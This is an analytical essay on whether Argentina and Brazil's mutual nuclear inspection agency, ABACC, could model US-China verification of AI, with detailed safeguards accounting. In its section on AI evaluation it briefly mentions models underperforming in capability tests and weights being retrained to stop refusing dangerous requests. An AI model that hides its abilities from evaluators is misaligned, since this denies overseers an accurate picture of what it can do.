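# Brazil and Argentina's mutual nuclear inspections as a model for the United States and China on AI

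## Nuclear safeguards, AI testing and the question that joins them

Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The two governments founded it in 1991, after a long rivalry, so that each could be sure the other was not building a bomb. The United States and China are now rivals in artificial intelligence, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up government talks on its risks. ABACC's record bears on whether American and Chinese experts could check each other's AI work in a similar way. Answering that question takes some knowledge of both nuclear inspection and AI testing, two fields that developed with little contact.

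### Why inspectors watch uranium and plutonium

Reactors and bombs both get their energy from splitting atomic nuclei, but only a few kinds of nucleus work in a bomb. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs, and about 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines high enriched uranium as 20% or more, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. The same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, which is the basic difficulty for all nuclear inspection.

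Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. It occurs in nature only in traces, but it forms inside ordinary reactors when uranium-238 captures a neutron and decays in two steps into plutonium-239. Even a state with a purely peaceful power programme therefore accumulates plutonium, which it could use in a weapon after separating it chemically from the used fuel.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount at which the possibility of a state making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for processing losses. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for high enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 70 kilograms of uranium-235 at a concentration of 0.7%.

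The IAEA also estimates how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into bomb parts. Plutonium or high enriched uranium metal would take seven to ten days, used reactor fuel one to three months, and low enriched uranium three to twelve months. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

Together the two numbers determine how often inspectors must visit so that nobody can remove a significant quantity unnoticed between visits. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the figure as the minimum for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's number. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore writes that because the agency is chronically short of money, any change is politically charged among its member states. The significant quantity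 is therefore partly a budget decision, even though it looks like a physical threshold, which is relevant when people regret that AI has no threshold as clear.

### Safeguards, the IAEA and ABACC

Safeguards use accounting, measurement and inspection to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. For states that have put their whole nuclear programme under inspection, the IAEA's definition of diversion includes material removed "for purposes unknown". A state that cannot account for its material therefore has a problem even if inspectors find no bomb or plan for one.

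In its general brochure on safeguards, the IAEA compares the core of the work to a bank audit. A plant keeps records of its nuclear material, and the state sends reports to the agency. Inspectors compare the two, then check whether the material is actually there by counting items, weighing them, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched what the inspectors counted. Counting alone would not be enough, because a cheat can replace real fuel elements with dummies or borrow material from another plant for an inspection, both of which the IAEA lists as tricks it has to guard against.

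An audit like this tests whether a declaration is correct, but does much less to show whether it is complete. That weakness became widely known in 1991, when inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a country already under safeguards. The IAEA had been good at checking what states declared but was poorly equipped to find undeclared work. It responded with new methods, such as swiping dust from surfaces and analysing it for traces of such work. It also introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. By mid-2024, 142 states had one in force. A declaration about AI can also be correct but incomplete, and its completeness is probably harder to establish than its correctness.

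The legal framework is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and now has 191 parties. Its first three articles, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, set out the central bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them, and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. States that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others get them.

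The United States and China are two of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not oblige them to accept inspection. Both have instead voluntarily offered some of their civil facilities for safeguards, which the IAEA applies at a selection of them. Any AI version of ABACC would therefore require inspections of two countries that the nuclear system exempts from compulsory inspection.

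The IAEA was founded in 1957, and any state can join. According to the brochure, it had safeguards agreements in force with 190 states in 2023. That year its inspectors made 3,136 verification visits and spent 14,302 days in the field, on a regular safeguards budget of €162 million.

ABACC does the same kind of work for Argentina and Brazil. The two countries created it through the Bilateral Agreement, which they signed at Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), they renounced nuclear weapons in that agreement and undertook to use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. ABACC applies one set of accounting and inspection rules, the Common System, to all the nuclear material in both countries. Its most distinctive practice is cross-inspection, in which experts from each country inspect the other's plants. Since 1994 it has worked alongside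 the IAEA under a four-party treaty, the Quadripartite Agreement. Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, calls it the world's only bilateral nuclear safeguards agency. ABACC's leaders, in its *Messages from the Secretaries*, present it as a possible inspiration to other regions. But one of two directors Dunlap interviewed in 2014 was much less hopeful that the model would be adopted elsewhere.

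### What AI evaluators test

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and adjust them, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the model gives useful output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, and anyone can download and test these open-weight models without permission. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, so a frontier model from two years ago is unlikely to be one today.

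Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Analysts measure it in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. A company that trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, for example, uses 21.6 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 90). If each chip averages 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run takes about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Work on that scale needs specialised chips, a large building and a lot of electricity, which is why people looking for an AI counterpart to plutonium tend to start with compute.

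Compute is only partly like plutonium. It measures what went into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount. Weights are even less like plutonium. If a plant loses 8 kilograms of plutonium, a careful audit can find the shortfall, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find.

People have to test a model to learn what it can do, and these tests are called capability evaluations. To find out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, testers might build a small computer network with known weaknesses, give the model the tools a human hacker would use, instruct it to break in, and repeat the attempt many times. They then report a success rate, such as 17 in 50 attempts. Seventeen successes prove that the model can break into the network, but 50 failures would be weak evidence that it can't, since the testers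 may have given poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have performed below its real ability.

Governments run such tests as well as companies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models. Government evaluators can bring knowledge that companies lack, especially about weapons and how hostile states attack computer networks. But they examine only the models that developers hand over or have already published. Their job is much narrower than that of an IAEA inspector, who arrives with a list of what should be in the building and has the right to go in and look.

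### Evaluation and verification

Evaluation and verification are easy to confuse because both involve experts, tests and reports. Evaluation measures what a model can do, as the break-in test does, and the result does not depend on whether anyone has promised anything. Verification means checking whether another party is keeping a commitment, so it cannot begin until a commitment exists.

After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government could use capability scores to check whether the other was keeping to this agreement. An inspector would need to see how orders pass through a military command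 system and who can stop them. Few armed forces would show this to an adversary, and an engineer could change the software the day after the inspector left.

Other promises would bring evaluation and verification closer together. Suppose both governments promised that no company in their territory would release a model that passed a certain hacking test until the company had added protections. Inspectors would then use evaluations to verify the promise, as nuclear inspectors use scales and radiation detectors. Running the test would be the easier part. The inspectors would also have to establish that the model they tested was the one the company ran for its customers, and that the company had no better model they had not heard of. These correspond to correctness and completeness in nuclear inspections, and no test of a single model can establish completeness.

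So the United States and China could cooperate extensively on evaluation without any verification. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side could test its own models at home and tell the other only about its methods. That would be useful but far short of the mutual inspections that Argentina and Brazil carry out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies an earlier hurdle, arguing that an endorsement at the top yields "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models and follow through on what leaders agree.

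### Before a universal agency, or instead of one

People who propose an ABACC for AI can mean two things. They can mean that American and Chinese inspectors could start before a universal AI agency exists, and that such an agency could later build on what they had learned. Or they can mean that a two-country inspectorate could be permanent, with no universal agency.

The second is a much larger claim. An inspectorate that comes first can leave gaps for a later body to fill. It can ignore a third country with a strong AI industry for a few years, and it can tolerate the suspicion that its two members are going easy on each other. A permanent substitute has to deal with both problems. Other governments would have to trust two powers that no outsider could check, and a company that disliked the rules could move its work to a country outside them.

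When Argentina and Brazil founded ABACC in 1991, the IAEA was already 34 years old. It had concluded its first safeguards agreement in 1959, with Canada, and carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. It had also defined nuclear material, decided what amounts should cause concern, trained inspectors and written model agreements. ABACC's founders could adopt all of this, and they signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which brought in the IAEA, less than five months after the Bilateral Agreement. AI has no such body, so an American and Chinese inspectorate would have to decide for itself what to count and where to set the limits.

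Argentina and Brazil did set up their two-country arrangement before either belonged to the NPT. Neither was a member in 1991. They joined later in the decade, and in Dunlap's account ABACC created the trust that made this possible. The case therefore offers some support for the idea that mutual inspection can lead two wary states into a universal system, provided that such a system already exists.

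That proviso is currently hard to meet for AI. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed global AI regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If Washington keeps that position, a two-country arrangement may be the only kind available for some time, and one meant as a first step could become a substitute for global regulation by default.

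## How ABACC's accounts and inspections work

A two-country inspectorate for AI would need inspectors and rules for them to apply. ABACC has had both since 1992, when it carried out its first inspections. According to ABACC's own history, Argentina and Brazil approved the rules, called the Common System, in a 1990 declaration and founded the agency the following year to run the system.

The Common System is mostly bookkeeping. It has general procedures that apply in both countries and an application manual for each plant.

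### The Commission, the Secretariat and the inspectors

A four-member Commission governs ABACC. Each government appoints two members, so neither country can outvote the other. The Commission sets guidelines for the agency, supervises its work and appoints its inspectors. In 2022, according to Dunlap, each country's members were one official from its foreign ministry and one from its nuclear authority.

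The Secretariat does the daily work from an office in Rio de Janeiro. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists its staff as twelve officers, six Argentine and six Brazilian, and eleven administrative and auxiliary employees. An Argentine and a Brazilian hold the two top posts, Secretary and Deputy Secretary, and swap them every year.

Below them are four technical sections, each led jointly by an Argentine and a Brazilian officer, so an officer who wanted to hide an awkward result would have to get it past a counterpart from the other country. Tropepi and Danese (2025), the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations, describe the sections in *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda*, in which they asked the General Assembly to make ABACC an observer. The planning and evaluation section decides how to inspect each type of plant and judges the results. Operations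 schedules and runs the inspections, accounting processes the figures, and technical support looks after the equipment and sends samples to laboratories. The two remaining officers handle money and outside relations.

ABACC has no full-time inspectors. Each government nominates people who work in its own nuclear industry, and the Secretariat calls them up for particular missions. They belong to ABACC only during a mission, then return to their ordinary jobs. In 2024 the agency listed 100 inspectors, 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines, and called on 55 of them.

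Tropepi and Danese say that cross-inspection helps to keep the results impartial. An inspector checking a neighbour's plant has no employer there to protect and comes from the country with the most to lose if the neighbour cheats. Cross-inspection also gives each country direct knowledge of the other's plants. If Argentine engineers have been inside a Brazilian enrichment plant, Argentina does not have to rely on an international official's summary of what is there.

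Inspectors from the industry also understand the technology they inspect. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of ABACC's two directors of planning and evaluation when Dunlap interviewed her in 2014, contrasted them with IAEA inspectors, who may have to examine technology they do not know in detail. Someone who runs a fuel plant in Argentina should notice an unnecessary pipe in a Brazilian one.

ABACC's inspectors come from two small industries that take turns checking each other, and an Argentine inspector who is strict in Brazil can expect the same treatment for Argentina's plants. The two countries could therefore tacitly agree to go easy on each other. Nothing in ABACC's published record suggests that this has happened, although a successful agreement would leave little trace. IAEA inspectors also check the same plants, which provides some protection.

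In *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, Marzo (2025), who was ABACC's Secretary in 2024, describes the agency as independent of the two governments. This is truer of how the Secretariat reaches its findings than of the agency as a whole, since the governments appoint the Commission, nominate the inspectors and fund ABACC.

Part-time inspectors need regular training, and ABACC trained 51 of them in 2024. Some of the training covers the other country's equipment. In August 2025, for example, ABACC taught twelve Brazilian inspectors about the surveillance systems in Argentine plants, including a new one that uses a curtain of laser light. In October 2026 ten new Argentine inspectors took the general safeguards course, which can be as short as a week only because they already work in the nuclear industry.

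The state owns most of the nuclear industry in both Brazil and Argentina, which makes it easier to lend out staff. In AI, people with equivalent knowledge mostly work for private companies. An American engineer sent to inspect a Chinese laboratory might be inspecting a direct competitor of their employer.

### One plant over a year

Suppose a Brazilian plant presses low enriched uranium powder into pellets and packs them into fuel for a power reactor. Before any uranium arrives, the operator tells the Brazilian regulator where material enters the building, which machines process it, where staff store it and which instruments measure it. The regulator passes this design information to ABACC. ABACC's Secretariat draws a boundary around the part of the plant that will have a single account, and picks the points where inspectors will measure material crossing it.

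Argentine inspectors walk through the plant to check that it matches the description. Someone could use a door or pipe missing from the drawings to take uranium out without it being weighed. The inspectors return from time to time because operators alter their plants. ABACC made 61 of these design visits in 2024.

When production starts, the operator keeps two sets of records. Accounting records list the amount of uranium in the plant and every change in it. Operating records show how the staff arrived at those amounts, including when they last calibrated a scale. The regulator uses these records to report to ABACC on each delivery and shipment, and once a year on the whole stock.

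ABACC's accounting officers processed 579 such reports from the two countries in 2024. Much of their work is looking for figures that don't match. If one plant reports sending 200 kilograms to another, and the other reports receiving 199, either a measurement was wrong or a kilogram went missing in transit. The officers send the data on to the IAEA, so both agencies use the same numbers.

ABACC inspectors arrive several times a year, sometimes for short-notice random inspections. These work because the plant must declare its movements of material promptly, before anyone there knows whether inspectors will come to check them. An operator who declared a false delivery would risk inspectors arriving while the container was still on site.

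On arrival, the inspectors check the records against the reports, count the containers and weigh some of them. They also hold radiation detectors against the outside of containers to measure how enriched the uranium is. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a particular energy, and the strength of that signal shows the level of enrichment. Each measurement takes minutes and leaves the container closed. In 2024 ABACC's inspectors made 1,581 of these measurements.

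Checking every container would take too long, so inspectors choose some at random. Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with a tenth of a significant quantity of uranium. A thief who wanted a full significant quantity would have to empty ten of them and refill them with something else. If inspectors test 20 containers at random, there is a 34% chance that they miss all ten. If they test 40, the chance falls to about 10%. Inspectors can therefore be fairly sure about a whole store after testing a fifth of it, provided the operator cannot predict which containers they will test.

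When each container holds more material, inspectors must test more containers to have the same chance of detecting a theft. If each container held a whole significant quantity, the thief would need to empty only one, and inspectors who tested 40 of the 200 would have a 20% chance of finding the empty container. They would have to test 180 to have a 90% chance. Inspectors therefore check a larger share of the items that contain the most sensitive material.

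Radiation readings are less exact than laboratory analysis, so inspectors also take small samples. In 2024 they collected 49, and laboratories measured the uranium content and the share of uranium-235. ABACC has no laboratory of its own and uses existing ones in the two countries. Dunlap reports that a sample from Brazil may go to Argentina, or the other way round. The laboratories take part in international tests to show that their results are reliable. ABACC (2025) reports that in one of these tests, which experts reviewed at the IAEA in October 2025, different laboratories analysed identical samples.

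Enrichment plants process uranium as uranium hexafluoride gas, which is corrosive and therefore awkward to sample. ABACC developed a way of trapping the gas in pellets of alumina (aluminium oxide). Tropepi and Danese call the method cheaper and less intrusive than the traditional ones. ABACC first published work on it in the 2000s or soon after, and inspectors first used it in a routine inspection in 2024. Even a small improvement in inspection can take more than a decade to reach the field, because other laboratories have to confirm that it works.

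Inspectors also wipe surfaces and send the dust for analysis, which they did 56 times in 2024. If a plant's operator declares that it enriches uranium to 4% but the dust contains particles of 60% uranium, the plant's account may be false even if it balances.

Between inspections, ABACC relies on seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is still intact at the next visit, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. ABACC used 1,265 seals in 2024 and owned 47 of the 80 safeguards cameras in the two countries. At four nuclear power stations, the equipment sends a signal to ABACC's headquarters to show whether it is working, so that someone can repair a faulty camera before the gap in its recording becomes serious. If there is a gap, inspectors can no longer be sure that the contents of the room are unchanged, and they may have to count or measure everything in it again.

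Between April and September 2024, the operator of Angra 2, a Brazilian power reactor, moved used fuel from the reactor to a dry store. Inspectors find it hard to reach fuel once it is in dry storage, so they had to verify each transfer as it happened, and ABACC kept inspectors at the site almost continuously. At Atucha I in Argentina, where the operator was also moving used fuel to a dry store, ABACC relied on monitoring equipment that runs without an inspector present.

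Once a year, staff at the imaginary fuel plant list every container, rod and tray of pellets, and inspectors verify the list in their most thorough visit of the year. The verified list makes it possible to balance the plant's account. ABACC made 48 of these inventory inspections in 2024.

### The material balance

The calculation is the same as for a warehouse:

unaccounted-for material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

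Suppose, as an illustration, that the plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships 480 as finished fuel. Its books say that it should have 1,020 kilograms. The inspectors verify a closing stock of 1,018, so the balance is:

(1,000 + 500 − 480) − 1,018 = 2 kg

If a plant's accounts show 2 kilograms of uranium missing, nobody has necessarily taken it. Powder sticks to the inside of pipes and filters, scrap is hard to measure, and every scale has some error. ABACC has to determine whether 2 kilograms is more than these factors would normally explain.

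Suppose that the plant can measure each of the four amounts with a typical error of 0.2%. That is 2 kilograms for the opening stock, 1 for receipts, 0.96 for shipments and 2.04 for the closing stock. Independent errors partly cancel, so the way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root:

√(2² + 1² + 0.96² + 2.04²) ≈ 3.2 kg

A plant that had lost nothing would often show a difference of 2 kilograms. One scale reading 0.2% too low at the final stocktaking would also make the closing stock appear about 2 kilograms short.

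The amount is also far below the IAEA's significant quantity for low enriched uranium, which is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. If the uranium is enriched to 4%, 2 kilograms contain 0.08 kilograms of uranium-235, about a thousandth of that threshold. The whole closing stock contains only about 41 kilograms of uranium-235.

If the material were plutonium, the same two kilograms would be a quarter of a significant quantity, and the measurement error alone would be 3.2 kilograms. To keep false alarms to one in twenty, ABACC would have to investigate only differences of more than about 5.2 kilograms. Someone who stole 8 kilograms would then have about one chance in five of staying below that threshold. Inspectors at such a plant could not rely on an annual balance and would have to measure more often or watch the material directly.

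A thief could also take a little each year. Suppose the fuel plant showed a shortfall of 2 kilograms every year for ten years. No single year would look unusual, but the total would be 20 kilograms, and the combined error would have grown to only a little over 5 kilograms. The error grows slowly because each year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so a mistake in measuring it cancels out over the two years. A long run of small losses therefore stands out when a single small loss would not, which is a good reason to have a permanent inspectorate with long records.

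The formula does not reveal whether an operator has falsified the amounts that go into it. If inspectors count a convincing dummy as stock, the balance looks normal, and uranium that was never recorded does not affect it.

After the balance, the planning and evaluation section reviews the year's accounts, measurements, laboratory results and camera recordings together. The Secretariat then draws a conclusion about each country. In the summary of its 2024 report, it stated that it had found no evidence that either had broken its commitments. In the foreword, Marzo wrote that both had complied. The summary's wording is safer because inspectors can report only on what they looked for.

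### When the figures do not match

Small differences between a plant's books and its stock are normal, and an exact match every year would look suspicious. If a difference is too large for measurement error to explain, inspectors first check for ordinary causes, such as a wrong entry in the books or a delivery recorded on the wrong date. They may also weigh containers again or ask the operator to search the pipes for leftover powder.

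If none of this settles the matter, ABACC treats it as an anomaly. According to Tropepi and Danese, the planning and evaluation section then informs the rest of the Secretariat and proposes what to do, and the Commission is responsible for telling the governments. The Bilateral Agreement then requires the country concerned to correct the problem. If the Commission finds that a country has failed to keep its commitments, it must inform both governments.

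If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other may terminate it or suspend all or part of it, and must notify the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States, the regional body for the Americas. Neither government has used this clause. ABACC itself cannot fine anyone, seize material or close a plant.

If Brazil were caught making a bomb, Argentina's main right under the agreement would be to leave it, which would free Argentina from its own promise not to build one and end its inspections of Brazil. This right can deter cheating because both countries would lose something they value if the agreement ended. It is much less useful against a minor violation, since neither country would want to end the whole system over a few kilograms of powder. The only lesser step is to suspend part of the agreement. The IAEA's Board can refer a case to the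 UN Security Council, which ABACC cannot do.

The Commission could also be a weak point in a crisis, because half its members would come from the accused country and could dispute the evidence or delay a decision. But cross-inspection makes it hard to keep the evidence from the other government, since its own citizens would have collected it and one of its officers would have helped evaluate it. If the United States and China copied ABACC, they might benefit more from this flow of information than from a joint verdict, because each would know what its own experts had seen even if the two sides could not agree on a finding.

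### Workload, staff and cost

At the end of 2024, ABACC had 75 facilities under its safeguards. Here is how many were in each country and what inspection work ABACC did at them that year.

| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fuel conversion and fabrication plants | 9 | 2 |
| Uranium enrichment plants | 2 | 3 |
| Power reactors | 5 | 3 |
| Research reactors and similar units | 6 | 7 |
| Laboratories, stores and other sites | 28 | 10 |
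| **All facilities** | **50** | **25** |
| Annual inventory inspections | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Design visits | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days of inspection effort | 156 | 387 |

A few of the facilities were still under construction. Argentina has twice as many facilities as Brazil, but inspections in Brazil took more than twice as much effort, mainly because of the fuel transfers at Angra 2. ABACC's summary gives the increase in inspection effort over 2023 as 60%. The foreword gives it as nearly 40%, which is the summary's figure for inspectors' availability.

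Brazil also received 15 of the 17 unannounced inspections. Its three enrichment plants are probably a large part of the reason, because an operator with centrifuges could try to enrich uranium to higher levels between visits and remove the traces before the next one. Inspectors have another reason to arrive without notice, which is that Brazil hides parts of its centrifuges from them to protect its technology.

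According to Dunlap, ABACC pays particular attention to Brazil's centrifuge plants and to Argentina's fuel plants and reactors that run on natural uranium. Operators can refuel these reactors without shutting them down, so used fuel, which contains plutonium, can leave the core on any day. Inspectors therefore need equipment that monitors the fuel continuously, whereas at many other reactors they can wait for the annual shutdown. Most of the 28 Argentine sites in the table's "other" row are of much less concern.

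Together the facilities held 4,655 significant quantities of nuclear material in 2024. Much of this is probably plutonium that has not been separated from used reactor fuel, so the total does not mean that Argentina and Brazil could make 4,655 bombs.

ABACC's workload has been steady. Its *Annual Report 2020* (2021) records 114 inspections despite the pandemic, and Dunlap adds that inspectors also made 70 design visits and spent 889 inspector-days that year. There were 112 inspections in 2024. The latest figures on ABACC's website, for 2025, show 119 inspections at 75 facilities, 98 listed inspectors and 4,780 significant quantities of material.

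For 2024, ABACC reports 543 inspector-days of inspection effort and about 1,200 of "availability", which presumably includes travel and other time on a mission. Dunlap gives 889 days for 2020 but does not specify which measure this is, so it is unclear whether the work has grown or shrunk. Marzo says that three or four inspectors are on a mission on an average day, which fits the availability figure, since 1,200 days a year is about 3.3 a day.

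ABACC's inspectors spend a small part of the year inspecting. The 55 it called on in 2024 averaged about ten days of inspection each, or 22 days measured by availability. Marzo reports that by April 2025 ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced.

ABACC costs little to run. Dunlap puts its budget at about $5 million a year, based on a statement Marzo made in 2018, and the two countries split it equally. That is about $67,000 for each of the 75 facilities. The true cost of the inspections is probably higher, because the inspectors have other employers and the laboratories belong to national institutions. ABACC and the IAEA both save money by sharing cameras and measuring equipment.

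A cost of $5 million would not be a serious obstacle for Washington or Beijing, and even a hundred times as much would be small beside what American and Chinese companies spend on AI. But ABACC is cheap partly because Argentina and Brazil already had nuclear regulators, trained engineers and laboratories when they created it, and because every operator already had reason to weigh its uranium, which is expensive.

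## Four answers for Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would have to build more from scratch than Argentina and Brazil did, and writers on AI governance disagree on whether the two countries should try. Some want them to start checking each other soon and bring in more countries later, while others think a deal between the two could be enough. A third group prefers an agency that includes more countries from the start. The most cautious want the two governments to discuss AI safety without inspections.

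### The nuclear history that AI writers use

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an "ABACC for AI" under that name, although writers on AI governance borrow heavily from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history. These works cover the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, or domestic safety rules. The IAEA is the most popular institutional model, and Hatz cites ten works that discuss it.

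Other writers turn to the NPT, or to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles. Several study the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected. Hatz's review does not mention ABACC.

Part of the reason may be that Hatz's review covers works in English and relied on search terms such as "IAEA" and "arms control", while much of the writing on ABACC is in Portuguese or Spanish. ABACC's size probably matters too. Writers who worry about the United States and China look for precedents set by superpowers or global bodies, and ABACC covers only two countries, neither of them a superpower.

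ABACC has attracted more interest in other fields. *Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, applies ABACC's lessons to minerals such as lithium and niobium. According to *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics*, in The Loop, the two-country approach may suit other cases, particularly since Argentina and Brazil were longstanding rivals. But *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, from the German research group VeSPoTec, notes that some experts doubt anyone could copy the institution elsewhere.

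The arguments for the four positions therefore rest mostly on other precedents, and ABACC's record helps some of them more than others.

### Inspect each other first and widen later

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each area, the strongest inspection system replaced a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones, where the stakes were higher.

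Baker concludes that governments should build an "initial, incomplete verification system" for AI early, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. This would make the next system easier to build, because officials would already have settled questions such as whether a foreign inspector may enter a private data centre, and companies would have learned in low-stakes cases whether inspections expose their secrets. Baker also wants engineers to develop ways of checking AI chips without revealing the data on them. With both preparations, Baker expects the main difficulties of verifying large-scale AI training to be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control.

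The track record is encouraging. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, and those systems caught the few known serious attempts to cheat. Cheating that was never detected would not appear in this record. The systems' weaker predecessors sometimes failed, as in Iraq.

Every strong system in Baker's pattern began as a weak one, but some weak systems stay weak. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest example, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a biological weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people. The West learned about the programme from defectors. The United States rejected a proposed verification protocol in 2001, and the convention still has no formal way to check compliance. A strong AI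 inspectorate probably has to start small, but starting small doesn't guarantee that it will become strong.

ABACC fits the pattern if the cooperation that preceded it counts. By 1991 Argentine and Brazilian scientists and officials had already taken part in years of working groups, exchanges and visits, according to VeSPoTec. The inspectorate itself covered all the nuclear material in both countries from the start.

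Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks Washington and Beijing don't need to trust each other before they begin. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, points out that Cold War arms control did not wait for trust, since seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections meant neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to develop tests and records that outsiders can check, so that less depends on political trust.

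Dong's account of why cooperation keeps failing also supports creating a body that both countries run. Beijing sees a testing system that American institutions designed around American models as serving American companies, and Washington sees little value in a Chinese safety pledge that outsiders can't check. If only one side designed the inspections, the other would have reason to dismiss the results. ABACC's joint leadership avoids this problem.

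Engineers have started to build some of the tools. Amodo, a hardware company, is developing a pilot system, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* followed a July 2026 request by leading figures from the major AI developers for the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI work. Amodo argues that verification would let the United States and China slow down together without naive trust. The two sides would first agree on a few narrow claims, such as that a set of chips is running a finished model and not training a new one. Outsiders would then check those claims without seeing the model's weights or the customers' data.

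*If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes a similar case. It starts from the premise that adversaries who do not trust each other at all can still make a deal, provided they design it around their distrust from the beginning.

Together, these writers describe most of the parts of an AI version of ABACC, but none of them describes the whole system. Baker's argument concerns the order in which to build the parts, and would suit a two-country system or a larger one. Dong includes researchers from Europe and Singapore. Amodo is building instruments, but somebody would still have to decide who operates them and what happens when they detect a violation.

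The vaguest part is how the system would expand to other countries. With no AI counterpart to the IAEA, the United States and China would write the first rules themselves, and other countries would have to join a system they had no part in designing. The two founders might also come to prefer keeping it to themselves.

### Let a deal between the two countries be enough

The case for an agreement between only two countries rests on the concentration of advanced AI. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, call the United States and China the world's leading AI powers, and a Tsinghua University report, CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), describes them in almost the same terms. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an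 NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules on frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. If most of those companies are in the United States and China, an agreement between the two governments can cover them.

Two governments can also decide things faster than a larger group. Wasil and colleagues compared five international security arrangements and found that bodies that need everyone's consent can become deadlocked. Their example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, where Russia has blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods. Bilateral agreements such as START can avoid this.

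If each member of a body independently objected to one proposal in ten, two members would both accept 81% of proposals (0.9 × 0.9), while the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement would all accept about 1% (0.9⁴²). The real gap is smaller because allies tend to agree with one another. A two-country body can also be stuck for years if its members fall out, since there are no other members to outvote them.

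Secrecy is another argument for keeping the group small. Each inspector who enters an AI laboratory may learn something valuable, and a worldwide agency would recruit inspectors from dozens of countries. In a two-country system, Washington and Beijing would each have to worry about only one foreign intelligence service, although it is the one each worries about most.

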